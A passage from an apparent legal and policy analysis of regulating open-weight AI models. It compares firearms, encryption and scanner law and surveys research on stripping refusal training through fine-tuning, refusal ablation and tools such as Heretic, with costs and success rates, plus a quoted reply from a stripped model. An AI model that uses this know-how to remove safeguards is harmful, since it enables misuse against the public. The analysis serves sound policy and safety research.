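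NTIA acknowledged that its evidence was weak. It called quantifying marginal risks and benefits "extremely difficult", as quoted in Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024). Researchers mostly study models that are already public, so proof that a release was dangerous may come only after the release. Because nobody can recall released weights, regulators who wait for proof can lose their only chance to act.

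### US policy since the report

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, ending the process that had produced the report, but the argument returned in the summer of 2026. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, one of a wave of open models that rivalled leading American systems, and some officials in Washington considered restricting open weights.

Industry objected in an open letter dated 24 July, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) reports that 235 companies signed it, including Nvidia, Amazon and, later, OpenAI. The signatories concede that developers cannot control weights once they are released and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argue that defenders need models comparable to the attackers', that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot see, and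 that policymakers should avoid "premature restrictions". Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026) reported that OpenAI's Greg Brockman had also signalled opposition to a ban on Chinese models.

On 4 August the White House told leading American developers that its voluntary testing of new models would not cover open-weight ones, The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reported. CNN's *Open vs. closed* (2026) said the exclusion applied "at least for now". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had wanted mandatory reviews of both open-weight and closed models. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed in September, relies on internal controls and outside auditors. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has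 no formal enforcement mechanism.

Like NTIA's recommendation, the August decision leaves open weights unrestricted, but it omits much of the monitoring. NTIA had wanted criteria for deciding which models the government should test before anyone published their weights. Without such tests, officials have less evidence about marginal risk while they can still use it. The industry letter has a similar gap because it calls for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", which for an open model would come too late to stop the release.

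### Who decides what a model will say

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote Heretic, a free program that automates the removal of refusals from open-weight models, opposes safeguards partly on political grounds. In WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report from 2026, he compares AI to a search engine and says criminals use it because models are tools. He objects that a "very small set of entities" decides what is acceptable, which he finds intellectually stifling. He also fears that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will keep their power permanently.

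Kapoor and colleagues make a milder version of this point. They argue that open models have the benefit of letting more people decide what a model may say, because closed developers otherwise make that decision alone for a technology that increasingly controls access to information. The concern has some basis, since OpenAI chose who got Astra's cybersecurity abilities first when it released them in stages.

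The comparison with a search engine is the weaker part of Weidmann's case. Samuel Hunter, a researcher at a counterterrorism centre in Nebraska, told NPR that some altered models respond enthusiastically to talk of building a bomb, and he worries about the effect on isolated people. A search engine does not encourage its users like this. A model can also work through a problem with someone step by step, so it may add help even when each piece of information is already online.

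The political argument does not depend on marginal risk, so it would still have force if unrestricted models were somewhat dangerous. But it applies much better to refusals about drugs, sex or politics than to refusals to help with a biological weapon, because few people think everyone should have equal access to that help. It also does not support a law under which models are tested as supplied. Weidmann's program lets an ordinary user remove the supplied refusals in minutes, so a regulator has good reason not to rely on them.

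### A baseline that moves

Marginal risk is measured against a baseline, and each new release can raise that baseline. Suppose a regulator accepts any model that adds no more than 5% to the risk from the models before it. After twenty releases that each add 5%, the risk is about 2.65 times its starting level (1.05²⁰), although every release passed. The *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a "slippery slope" to judge open releases against earlier open releases. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Marginal Risk is BS*, adds that a developer can make any increase look acceptable by dividing it into smaller steps.

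Companies have already written such comparisons into their rules. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, referred to competitors' models when assessing their own. Under some of these rules, a company could weaken its safeguards if a rival released a similar model with weaker ones. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can judge a rival's abilities and safeguards accurately enough to do this. They also point out that total risk can rise even when a new model is no more capable than existing ones. Some harms, such as bad medical advice, grow with the number of users, and people may combine two models to do what neither could do alone.

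One reply is to fix the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates comparisons with a world without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, from comparisons with the riskiest models now available. With a fixed baseline, the whole 165% increase in the example above would count. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says a fixed baseline has the advantage of consistency but warns that a developer held to one could fall behind competitors with weaker safeguards. NTIA's thresholds could serve a similar purpose, since officials would set them in advance and could act when total risk crossed them. Tse and colleagues also keep marginal risk but want developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend calls for a stricter threshold.

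Supporters' better reply is that a restriction is worthwhile only if it prevents harm. If anyone can already download a model with a dangerous ability, blocking one more copy adds a burden without reducing the danger. The total danger may well be unacceptable, but it then needs a different remedy, such as controls on the physical materials for a weapon or better defences for the systems under attack.

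Counting only the risk that a developer adds works better for a single company than for a legislature. A commenter on *Marginal Risk is BS* began to develop an example in which three developers each have an independent 80% chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is then 99.2%. If one developer stops, it falls only to 96%, so each can truthfully say that it adds little risk, but a law that binds all three can remove the whole risk.

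However, American law does not bind every developer. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that domestic rules penalising open models would let other countries take the lead in them. Once Moonshot or another foreign company has released an open model with a given ability, restricting an American model with the same ability achieves much less. This argument is weak for an ability that no open model has yet, because the first developer to publish the weights, wherever it is based, sets the baseline for everyone else.

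## The case for a test of difficulty, and how other laws apply one

A law that counts every ability someone could unlock or add covers both Model B, whose only safeguard is its refusals, and Model D, which would need long and expensive training to become dangerous. A law that tests models as supplied covers neither. On the middle view, the law should weigh each ability by how easily someone could unlock or add it, so B's knowledge of pathogens counts almost in full and D's potential counts for very little.

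The case for a test of difficulty is that the harder a safeguard is to remove, the fewer people have both the motive and the means to remove it, so the risk falls even though the same knowledge is still in the weights. A safeguard that takes ten minutes to remove stops only people who won't make a small effort, but one that takes a team of specialists six months stops nearly everyone except governments and large companies, some of which could get the same results without the model.

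This approach also gives developers a reason to build safeguards that last, because a model is exempt from the law if its safeguards are hard enough to remove. In 2024, SIIA proposed a version of this that would have exempted models whose safeguards made dangerous modification extremely difficult. But a model is either covered or exempt, so "in proportion" becomes a cut-off in practice, and the law has to specify how difficult removal must be.

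### "Easily", "readily" and "foreseeably"

"Easily" in the Biden order and "readily" in many older laws both measure effort, and at least one statute uses "easily" to define "readily". American disability law requires businesses to remove physical barriers where this is "readily achievable". The Department of Justice's *28 CFR Part 36, Appendix B* (1991) repeats the statute's definition, "easily accomplishable and able to be carried out without much difficulty or expense". Officials must consider the business's resources, so a ramp may be readily achievable for a supermarket chain but not for a corner shop. Similarly, modifying a very large model by retraining it might be routine for a company with its own data centre but impossible for a student, so a law that uses either word needs to specify whose effort it means.

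"Readily" perhaps adds an element of speed. In 2021, US firearms regulators proposed defining a ready process as one that is "fairly or reasonably efficient, quick, and easy" but not necessarily the quickest or easiest available, according to the trade magazine Small Arms Review. If anyone could start a modification with one command but it took six weeks to run, it would be easy, but a court might hesitate to call it ready. The difference between easy and ready will seldom matter for AI.

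The ENFORCE Act's word "foreseeably" concerns prediction. It is familiar from negligence law, which holds people liable for harms that a reasonable person would have expected. The New York Court of Appeals applied the idea to a missing safeguard in Liriano v. Hobart (1998), after a teenage grocery worker lost a hand in a meat grinder whose safety guard had been removed. The court held that a manufacturer could be liable for failing to warn about a foreseeable modification, even where that modification, though foreseeable, ruled out a claim that the machine was badly designed.

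An expensive change can still be predictable, so the Act's word "foreseeably" could cover Model D. It may cover more models over time, because each published method makes another modification predictable. A court could read the word more narrowly, as "likely enough to worry about", though the bill contained no instruction to do so. Cost would then matter again, because people are less likely to make expensive changes.

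### Firearms

The most developed test of difficulty is in American firearms law. The Gun Control Act of 1968 requires gun manufacturers and dealers to obtain licences, keep records, mark guns with serial numbers and run background checks on buyers. It covers any weapon, "including a starter gun", that fires a projectile using an explosive or "may readily be converted" to do so. It also covers a weapon's frame or receiver, the part that houses the firing mechanism.

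In recent years companies began selling kits of parts that buyers finish at home, often without serial numbers. Police forces sent about 1,600 of the resulting "ghost guns" for tracing in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) responded with *Definition of ‘Frame or Receiver’ and Identification of Firearms* (2022), a rule that extended regulation to kits and unfinished frames that someone could readily complete. *Federal Judge Rules Biden-Era ‘Ghost Gun’ Rule Unconstitutional*, a report by Josh C on The Firearm Blog, lists the eight factors ATF uses to judge "readily": time, difficulty, expertise, equipment, availability of parts, expense, scope of the work, and feasibility.

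Manufacturers and hobbyists argued that the Act could never cover kits or unfinished frames, even nearly complete ones. The Supreme Court rejected that argument 7–2 in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025). Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the majority, used the statute's own example, the starter gun, as a benchmark. Starter guns fire blanks at races, and their makers deliberately block the barrels. A person with no special knowledge can convert one to fire bullets in less than an hour with a power tool from a hardware shop. Because Congress listed starter guns by name, that amount of work must count as ready conversion. One popular kit took less work, and an ATF tester who had never seen it before made a working pistol from it in 21 minutes, using common tools and YouTube videos.

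The starter gun's blocked barrel resembles refusal training. In both cases the maker obstructs an ability that the object would otherwise have. The blocked barrel does not exempt the starter gun, because an amateur can clear it in an hour.

Gorsuch compared deciding where to draw the line to taking grains from a heap of sand until there is no heap, and he left later cases to decide when a kit is too incomplete or too awkward to count. The Act does not cover every collection of parts that someone could turn into a gun with enough time, tools and expertise. ATF's rule also excludes raw castings and unmachined blocks.

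The Act also requires the object to be a weapon, so it does not cover an industrial tool that drives a projectile with an explosive charge. The Biden order and the ENFORCE Act had no equivalent condition. It is hard to see how they could have had one, since nobody makes a general-purpose model to culture pathogens. Their definitions therefore rely entirely on the words about modification and performance to exclude harmless models.

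The burden of proof falls mainly on the government. Justice Brett Kavanaugh noted in a separate opinion that prosecutors who allege a breach of the licensing, record-keeping or serial-number rules must show that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful. For background checks they need only show that the defendant knew the facts, which worried him because the line between covered and uncovered kits is unclear. The government also appears to have a burden when it seizes a gun. In *United States v. One TRW, Model M14*, an appeals court opinion by Moore, the owner of a rifle that could allegedly "be readily restored" to automatic fire argued that the government had not met its burden, and lost. A manufacturer in doubt does not have to wait for a prosecution, because it can send its product to ATF for a decision, as Justice Sonia Sotomayor pointed out.

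In August 2026 Reed O'Connor, a federal judge in Texas, held the kit and frame provisions unconstitutionally vague, as Josh C reports. The listed factors are not exhaustive and have no fixed weights, and O'Connor thought that applying them was a matter of "guesswork and intuition". He also held that the provisions violated the right to bear arms. His order protects only the plaintiffs, and only for four named products. ATF has pointed out that courts have repeatedly rejected the same objection to the word "readily" in the separate law on machine guns, in decisions going back at least to 1973. AmmoLand's *DOJ Reverse Course Again on Frames & Receivers Rule, New Rewrite Coming* (2026) reported in April that the Justice Department had promised to replace the rule, so it may not last in any case.

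O'Connor's objection would apply at least as strongly to the Biden order's "easily", because the order listed no factors for judging it. The objection would matter less if the only consequence were a report to the government, because American courts tolerate more vagueness where nobody faces prison. A licence requirement backed by criminal penalties, as export controls usually are, would need a more precise standard. One remedy, suggested by the starter gun, is for a statute to name a modification that everyone understands and count any other that takes no more time, money or skill.

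### Encryption

Export rules on encryption handle dormant abilities differently. A manufacturer may ship a product with strong encryption built in but switched off, and turn it on later for customers who pay or qualify. The Bureau of Industry and Security's guidance page *Cryptographic Activation* explains when such a product falls under the main encryption control.

The control does not apply to the product while its encryption still needs "cryptographic activation". This means enabling the encryption through a mechanism that the manufacturer provides and ties uniquely to one copy of the product or one customer, such as a licence key based on a serial number or a digitally signed certificate. Once the manufacturer activates the encryption, the control applies. If the activation mechanism is not secure, the control applies from the start. A copy of the control list at cur.at shows that it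 also covers software for activating the encryption, so an exporter who ships the dormant product freely still cannot email the unlocking program without restriction.

Similar reasoning appears in earlier rules for smaller products. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List* (2010) exempted certain devices that protect personal data if, among other conditions, the user could not access the encryption.

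These rules depend on who controls activation and whether the mechanism preventing it is secure, not on how many hours or dollars it would take to get around. The guidance does not specify how much of an attack a "secure mechanism" must withstand. A hosted model fits this scheme fairly well. When OpenAI gave selected customers fuller access to GPT-6 Astra's cybersecurity abilities, it controlled activation, and everyone else had the dormant version. Model B does not fit at all, because its refusals are in the same file that the user can edit, and the user needs no key from the developer. A developer could in principle publish weights with the dangerous part encrypted and issue keys to approved users, but any one of those users could then publish the decrypted weights. Manufacturers of network equipment do not have this problem to the same degree.

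It is less clear who must prove that a product's encryption is dormant. The 2016 revision moved the provision on dormant encryption from a list of exemptions into the definition, and the Bureau of Industry and Security states that this left its scope unchanged. The move could still matter in a dispute, because people who rely on an exemption often have to show that it applies to them. In practice, the exporter classifies its own product first and risks a penalty if the classification is wrong. A neighbouring exemption in the Bureau's *Commerce Control List* (2012) required exporters to provide technical details on request so that officials could check the claim. That seems a sensible minimum requirement for any developer who relies on a safeguard to stay outside a law.

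### Scanners, chips and chemical mixtures

In the early 1990s most mobile calls in the United States travelled as unencrypted analogue radio, and anyone with a suitable scanner could listen. In 1992 Congress told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to refuse authorisation to scanners that could receive the mobile-phone bands, or that were capable of "readily being altered by the user" to receive them. A manufacturer could keep its scanner legal by blocking those bands, but only if users could not readily remove the block.

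A scanner fails the FCC's rule if, for example, the user can restore the blocked bands by clipping the lead of a simple component, swapping a plug-in chip, or reprogramming a chip from a personal computer. In 1999 the FCC also required manufacturers to make the tuning circuits inaccessible and to design the scanner so that an attempt to modify it would probably break it. Manufacturers had to show this before sale, in an application that assessed how vulnerable the scanner was to modification and described the features meant to prevent it. Of these laws, this one is the closest to a legal standard of tamper resistance, meaning how well a safeguard survives deliberate changes.

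The export rule on AI chips did not specify how easy a modification had to be. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted sales to China of powerful chips that had, or were "programmable to have", a data-transfer rate of at least 600 gigabytes per second to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800, a version of its A100 limited to 400 gigabytes per second, and said that nobody could program it to go faster. Under the rule's wording, a chip would presumably count if a buyer could speed it up by programming, however hard that was, but not if speeding it up required physical rework. As with encryption, the exporter had to classify its own product and could ask the agency for a ruling.

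A year later the agency dropped transfer speed from the test and brought the A800 under export controls. Nvidia's limit on transfer speed had apparently held, but the slower chip was still good enough to train large models. An AI law could make the same mistake if it gave credit for a safeguard that was durable but blocked the wrong thing, such as a model's refusal to name a pathogen when it would still troubleshoot the laboratory work.

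United States drug law controls "listed chemicals", such as ephedrine, from which people make illegal drugs. It also controls mixtures containing them unless the Drug Enforcement Administration grants an exemption. A mixture qualifies only if people cannot easily use it in illicit production or readily recover the listed chemical from it. For many chemicals, the agency has set a concentration below which a mixture is exempt automatically. The manufacturer of a stronger mixture can apply for an exemption, but it must disclose the formula and explain why the chemical would be difficult to recover.

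A concentration limit will sometimes exempt a mixture that a good chemist could exploit, but it lets a manufacturer tell from its own recipe whether the law applies. Some AI laws set a limit on the computing power used in a modification for much the same reason.

### What the laws have in common

These laws all give credit for some obstacles, but not for those the user can easily undo. If the makers of starter guns had welded a hardened plug into every barrel, Gorsuch's reasoning would have been much harder to apply to them. The Biden order and the ENFORCE Act were harsher, at least on paper, than any of these older laws because they disregarded all technical safeguards, even those that no one could remove. A drafter who wanted to follow the older laws would delete the sentence that disregards safeguards and rely on the words about modification.

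Who has the burden of proof depends mostly on whether the product is already on the market. A scanner maker needs approval before it sells, and the maker of a mixture above the concentration limit has to apply for an exemption, so both have to provide the evidence. When a gun is already on the market, the government has to make the case. Open-weight developers should be treated like scanner makers and provide evidence before release, because nobody can recall the weights afterwards, even if the developer is prosecuted. A developer also knows more than a regulator about how it built its safeguard, although it has less reason to search hard for ways around it.

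Most of the laws also concern abilities already present in the object. A chemist recovers ephedrine from a mixture that contains it, and a key activates encryption that the manufacturer installed. Under an ATF ruling on machine guns, a weapon that can be "readily restored" to automatic fire is one that used to fire automatically and no longer does. A weapon that has never fired automatically counts as a machine gun only if it is "designed" to, and ATF took that to include guns with features that make automatic fire possible after a simple modification. On that basis, it classed a pistol called the KG-9 as a machine gun.

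The word "restored" fits Model B, because before its refusal training it would have continued a dangerous text like any other. Model D has never had the ability, so nobody could restore it. An AI law that used "restored" or "recovered" in place of "modified" would cover unlocking and leave out most cases of adding capability. The firearms rule on kits goes a little further, since it covers parts that have never been a gun, but the kit the Supreme Court relied on included every necessary component.

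### Models B and D under the firearms factors

ATF's factors are general enough to apply to an AI model with almost no changes. "Scope" means how much of the object the work must alter, and "feasibility" means whether the work would damage it or make it malfunction. The entries for Model D follow from its description as a weaker model that needs long, specialised training.

| Factor | Model B: remove the refusals | Model D: train in the missing ability |
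|---|---|---|
| Time | Minutes or hours | Months, including the collection of data |
| Ease | Run an existing program | Repeated experiments, some of which fail |
| Expertise | Enough to install software | Machine-learning engineers and weapons specialists |
| Equipment | A computer able to run the model | Many specialised chips for a long period |
| Availability of parts | Nothing is missing | Specialised data, some of it perhaps secret |
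| Expense | Small | Large |
| Scope | A narrow change in behaviour | A substantial body of new knowledge |
| Feasibility | The model usually stays useful | Other abilities may suffer, and success is uncertain |

If free programs such as Heretic work as described, B meets every part of the test and compares well with a starter gun. Only the equipment is in doubt, because the largest open-weight models run only on hardware that few people own, though they can rent it by the hour. Whether a regulator could take Heretic into account is also a legal question, since the Supreme Court left open whether ATF may consider tools and instructions when it decides how close an unfinished frame is to a finished one. If a regulator had to ignore Heretic and imagine a user starting from nothing, B would look much harder to modify than it is. Ignoring the program would make little sense, because it already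 exists and is free.

Model D fails on nearly every factor, so it is not "readily" or "easily" convertible, and only the ENFORCE Act's "foreseeably" is likely to cover it. The factors give less guidance for models that fall between these two. For example, a model might become dangerous after $200 of fine-tuning, but only on examples that a trained virologist has spent a month writing. Converting it is cheap and needs little equipment, but it is slow and takes rare expertise. Because the factors have no weights, two careful officials could disagree about this model without either being wrong, which is the same problem O'Connor complained about in another setting.

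### Where the comparison fails

Either the buyer or a seller has to finish each gun kit, so the time and skill required limit the number of guns. A modified model is a file, so once one person has done the work, everyone else can download a copy. If an engineer spends 200 hours modifying a model and 10,000 people download it, the work averages 72 seconds per download. The eight factors measure the wrong person's effort when they are applied to an ordinary user, who may need no expertise beyond finding the right page.

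The factors should therefore apply to the most capable person who is likely to make the modification and share it. Z.AI and Concordia AI reached a similar conclusion in their 2026 framework, which assesses open-weight models by what a well-resourced user could extract. But that standard may be too strict for Model D. Governments and large companies are best able to afford D's training, and a government that had built a weapons adviser would have good reason to keep it secret. The people who publish altered models are more often hobbyists and small teams. A reasonable test would be based on what such a team could do with a few months and a modest budget. It would leave hostile states to export controls, which are better suited to that problem.

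Difficulty also changes over time. A kit that takes an expert a week today will probably take about a week next year, and if a better tool appears, the manufacturer can redesign the kits it has not yet sold. A model might pass a test of difficulty at release and fail it six months later because someone has published a program that makes the model easier to modify. The law could then cover the model, but regulation would achieve little because the developer could not change the weights people had already downloaded.

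When open weights are released, a regulator has to judge how hard they will be to modify later, and the word "foreseeably" is useful for this. The ENFORCE Act applied the word to the modification itself, so a change could count however difficult or expensive it was. The word would work better if it applied to the ease of modification. "Could foreseeably become easy to modify" is awkward, but it would cover a model whose safeguards hold at first and are likely to fail within a year or two, and it would exclude Model D unless its training was about to become cheap.

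## How easily refusals are removed from open-weight models

Refusal training is a safeguard that quickly became easy to remove. *Badllama 3* (2024), a study of Meta's Llama 3 models, estimates that removing it took hundreds of hours of computing time in 2022, tens of hours in 2023 and minutes in 2024. An official who tested a model's refusals in 2024 against the best removal methods of 2022 would have greatly overestimated how hard they were to remove.

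Refusals are the only obstacle on Model B, and there are two main ways to remove them. Fine-tuning trains the model to answer harmful requests. Refusal ablation, popularly called abliteration, edits the weights directly without further training.

### Why refusals are fragile

Refusal training leaves a model's knowledge in its weights, so an attacker only has to remove the model's tendency to refuse, which takes much less work than teaching it a subject.

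Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found that the mechanism behind refusal can be very simple. A language model represents the text it has processed so far as a long list of numbers. A "direction" is a fixed pattern across that list, and the pattern can be strong or weak. In each of 13 open-weight chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, the researchers found a single direction on which refusal depended. After they erased it, the models largely stopped refusing a set of 100 harmful requests. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests too. For example, one declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga might be dangerous.

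A small edit to the weights can make the erasure permanent, so that the model can no longer produce the pattern. The edit requires no examples of harmful answers, and Arditi and colleagues found that it had little effect on the model's other abilities.

Later research has complicated this account, though not in a way that helps Model B. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal in three models, including refusals of requests that were too vague or beyond the model's abilities. Different kinds of refusal had clearly different directions, but removing the direction associated with safety still made refusals of harmful requests collapse. The models continued to refuse roughly 30% to 50% of the vague or impossible requests, but those refusals don't hinder an attacker.

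Recognising harm also seems to be separate from refusing. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, cites experiments in which models still represented a request as harmful internally after a jailbreak had stopped them refusing it. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports what looks like an example. A version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with its safeguards stripped, asked for help by a tester posing as a terrorist, began its answer with "A clever and concerning plan!" and then gave 20 suggestions. Training an open-weight model to recognise danger better may therefore do little to make it safer if an attacker can remove the step from recognition to refusal.

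### The first experiments

In October 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* how little fine-tuning it took to remove a model's refusals. They fine-tuned two chat models: Llama-2 7B, which is open-weight, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a hosted model that customers could fine-tune through OpenAI's service. They gave each model 330 requests that the developers' rules prohibited. GPT-4 graded the harm in every answer from 1 to 5, and the table shows the share of answers that got a 5.

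| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2 7B, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% to 88.8% | 0.3% to 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% to 91.8% | 0.3% to 80.0% |
| 10 examples teaching obedience, none of them harmful | 0% to 87.3% | 0% to 72.1% |
| A general set of questions and answers | 5.5% to 31.8% | 0.3% to 16.1% |
| A second general set | 4.5% to 23.9% | 0.6% to 12.1% |

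The starting figures differ because the researchers gave the models different standing instructions with each set of data. The third row gives the best result from several lengths of training.

Qi and colleagues undid much of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than $0.20. They concluded that safety training, which had used thousands or even millions of examples, had changed such models only superficially.

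The GPT-3.5 results matter for Model A if its developer sells fine-tuning. OpenAI screened customers' training data at the time but flagged none of the 100 harmful examples. A developer can improve its screening or mix safe examples into whatever a customer submits. When Qi and colleagues added 100 safe examples to the 100 harmful ones, the share of answers rated most harmful fell from 91.8% to 23.0%, still far above the original 1.8%. Model B's developer can do neither because it takes no part in the fine-tuning.

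That same month, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, reported similar results for larger models. They fine-tuned four open-weight models on one graphics chip for less than $200, including the cost of writing the training examples. The original Llama 2-Chat 70B refused 744 of 783 harmful questions, or 95%. The altered version refused five, or 0.6%. The model's score on a broad test of knowledge went from 62% to 63% after fine-tuning, so it had not become less capable.

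Refusal ablation worked less completely when Arditi and colleagues tested it in 2024 on 159 harmful requests. It succeeded 75% to 84% of the time with three models from Alibaba's Qwen family. With three Llama-2 models, it succeeded only 4% to 23% of the time when the standard safety instructions were included as text before the conversation, and 61% to 80% of the time without them. The higher range is the relevant one for Model B because whoever runs the model can delete those instructions.

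In July 2024, *Badllama 3* reported that fine-tuning removed the refusals of Llama 3 70B in 45 minutes for less than $2.50, and those of the 8B version in five minutes for less than $0.50. These costs are not exactly comparable with the earlier $200 budget, which included preparing the data. The changes fit in a file of under 100 megabytes that other people could add to their own copies of Llama.

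The Supreme Court's benchmark for "readily" in firearms law was a starter gun that an amateur can convert in less than an hour. In 2024, removing Llama 3's refusals met that standard for time and cost. It less clearly met the standard for skill, because the people doing it were still mostly researchers and experienced hobbyists.

### Refusals weakened by accident

The last two rows of the table describe fine-tuning that anyone might do for an ordinary purpose. The training data contained nothing harmful and nothing meant to undermine refusals, yet the share of the most harmful answers rose several-fold. One possible reason is that a model partly forgets earlier training when it learns something new.

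In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues tested this explanation. They fine-tuned two small open-weight models on general questions and answers, and the models then complied with substantially more of 440 unsafe requests in every case. When they instead fine-tuned one of the models on answers it had written itself, it kept most of its refusals. The loss of refusals therefore seems to come from the new material, not from fine-tuning itself.

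Chance also affects how many unsafe requests a fine-tuned model complies with. When the same model was fine-tuned on the same data with different random starting points, one copy complied with 73% of the requests and another with 82%. A regulator who tests a single fine-tuned copy could get a misleading answer, especially if a legal threshold lies between those two figures.

Fine-tuning a model for a harmless purpose weakens its refusals much less than a deliberate attack does, so it adds little to the risk from people who want a model without refusals. It matters more for businesses, which may unknowingly offer the public a weakened model. A law that covers models somebody "could easily modify" does not depend on intent, so an insurance company's fine-tuning counts as a modification even if the company did not mean to weaken the refusals.

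### Larger models have more to unlock

The early experiments measured whether a model would answer, but revealed little about whether its answers contained dangerous knowledge. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) tried to measure both. It defines the "safety gap" as the difference in dangerous capability between a model as supplied and the same model with its safeguards removed.

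Their estimate multiplies two scores. The first is accuracy on multiple-choice questions about subjects relevant to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. The questions are individually harmless, so models rarely refuse them, and the researchers worked out the model's preferred answer even when it would have refused. The second score is the share of openly dangerous requests that the model complies with. A model with 80% accuracy scores 0.04 if it complies with 5% of the requests and 0.76 if it complies with 95%.

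The researchers removed refusals from Meta's Llama 3 models, which range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and from Qwen 2.5 models, which range from 0.5 billion to 72 billion. The smallest Llama answered about 55% of the biology questions correctly and the largest about 85%. Removing the refusals hardly changed these scores, which is good evidence that refusal training leaves the knowledge in place. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests, while the modified models complied with up to 95%.

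The gap widened as the models grew, because larger models had more knowledge for an attacker to unlock. With refusals intact, the combined score stayed below 0.05 for nearly every Llama model. Llama 3.3 70B was an exception and complied more often even before modification. A regulator who tested these models only with refusals intact would have seen almost no difference between the smallest and the largest, and would have missed the widening gap, which matters most for open release.

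Models fine-tuned to remove refusals gave worse answers to harmless trivia questions. A grading model rated their answers 10 to 30 percentage points below those of the original models, although the gap was smaller for larger models. Refusal ablation caused hardly any loss in quality. An attacker who wants a useful model may therefore get better results from ablation, which needs no training.

The combined score is a rough estimate. Guessing would get about a quarter of the multiple-choice questions right, so 55% is less impressive than it looks. Multiplying the scores also assumes that a model is as accurate on dangerous requests as on harmless questions about related subjects. If it is less accurate on dangerous requests, the method overstates the gap. The study covered only two families of models, both now old, and neither had safeguards designed to resist tampering.

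### TamperBench

A broader comparison, *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering. The models had up to 8 billion parameters, and five were versions that other researchers had hardened. Eight kinds of tampering were forms of fine-tuning, two of them on harmless data, and the ninth interfered with the model's internal activity while it ran.

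The study measured harmfulness with an automated grader, which scored each answer to a harmful request from 0 to 1 according to whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. It measured general ability with 560 questions from a difficult exam covering many subjects. An attack counted only if the model's exam score fell by no more than 10% of its original value, for example from 50% to 45%.

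The second measure is needed because heavy training can make a model agree to everything but talk nonsense. When the researchers ignored the limit and maximised only harmfulness, the exam score of one model, Qwen3 8B, fell from 59% to 18%. A model in that state may look dangerous to the grader but be of little use to an attacker.

For all 21 models, at least one attack within the limit produced a harmfulness score above 0.74. The highest score for each ordinary model with 7 or 8 billion parameters was between 0.86 and 0.90. Some models had weak refusals as supplied. Mistral 7B Instruct, for example, scored 0.64 before any tampering. Llama 3 8B Instruct averaged 0.85 after malicious attacks and 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning.

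These are worst-case figures, because the researchers tried 40 versions of each attack on each model and kept the most harmful result that stayed within the limit on lost ability. A person making one attempt would often do worse. But if the law should judge Model B by the most capable person likely to alter it and share the result, the worst-case figure is the right one to use.

### Very large models

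There is less evidence for larger models, partly because the experiments need more expensive equipment. In a preliminary test of two larger models by Hossain and colleagues, using a common form of fine-tuning, size gave no protection. Llama 3 70B reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8B version, and Qwen3 32B reached 0.86, compared with 0.81 for its 8B version. Dombrowski and colleagues could fine-tune the 405-billion-parameter Llama only in a compressed form, and could not perform refusal ablation on it with their eight high-end chips.

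Today's leading open-weight models are larger still. Hadley (2026) says in *Guardrails Under Test* that refusal ablation has uncertain results at this scale and often makes a model perform worse. Hadley runs Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit that works to disrupt terrorist activity online. He also notes that researchers have removed refusals from Kimi K2, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters. In July 2026, just before Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K2's 2.8-trillion-parameter successor, Kimi K3, he wrote that nobody outside the company could tell how the new model would behave once people tried to remove its refusals.

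Developers could answer that question before they release a model by trying to remove its refusals and publishing the result. Hadley knew of no major open-weight release that had included such a test. It would supply the kind of evidence that American scanner makers had to provide before sale.

If someone with the hardware to run a model as big as Kimi K3 offers a copy with its refusals removed as an online service, the cost of that hardware no longer limits who can use the copy. Users would need only an account, and the original developer could not shut the service down.

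### Stripped models in circulation

In May 2026 the Financial Times used Heretic, Weidmann's free program for removing refusals, on Llama 3.3. According to *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, the Irish Times' reprint of the story, this took less than ten minutes and no specialist hardware. The altered model then answered questions about a lethal poison, which the original had refused to do. This shows more strongly than the earlier research that refusals are easy to remove, since journalists did it with a ready-made program.

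Weidmann said he had also removed the refusals from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. Google replied that abliteration was a known problem for all open models and that it tested its own models thoroughly before launch.

Several organisations have tried to count the altered models, but their figures measure different things.

| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About 600 in 2024, over 6,000 in May 2026 | Models listed as abliterated on Hugging Face | NPR, carried by WXXI News |
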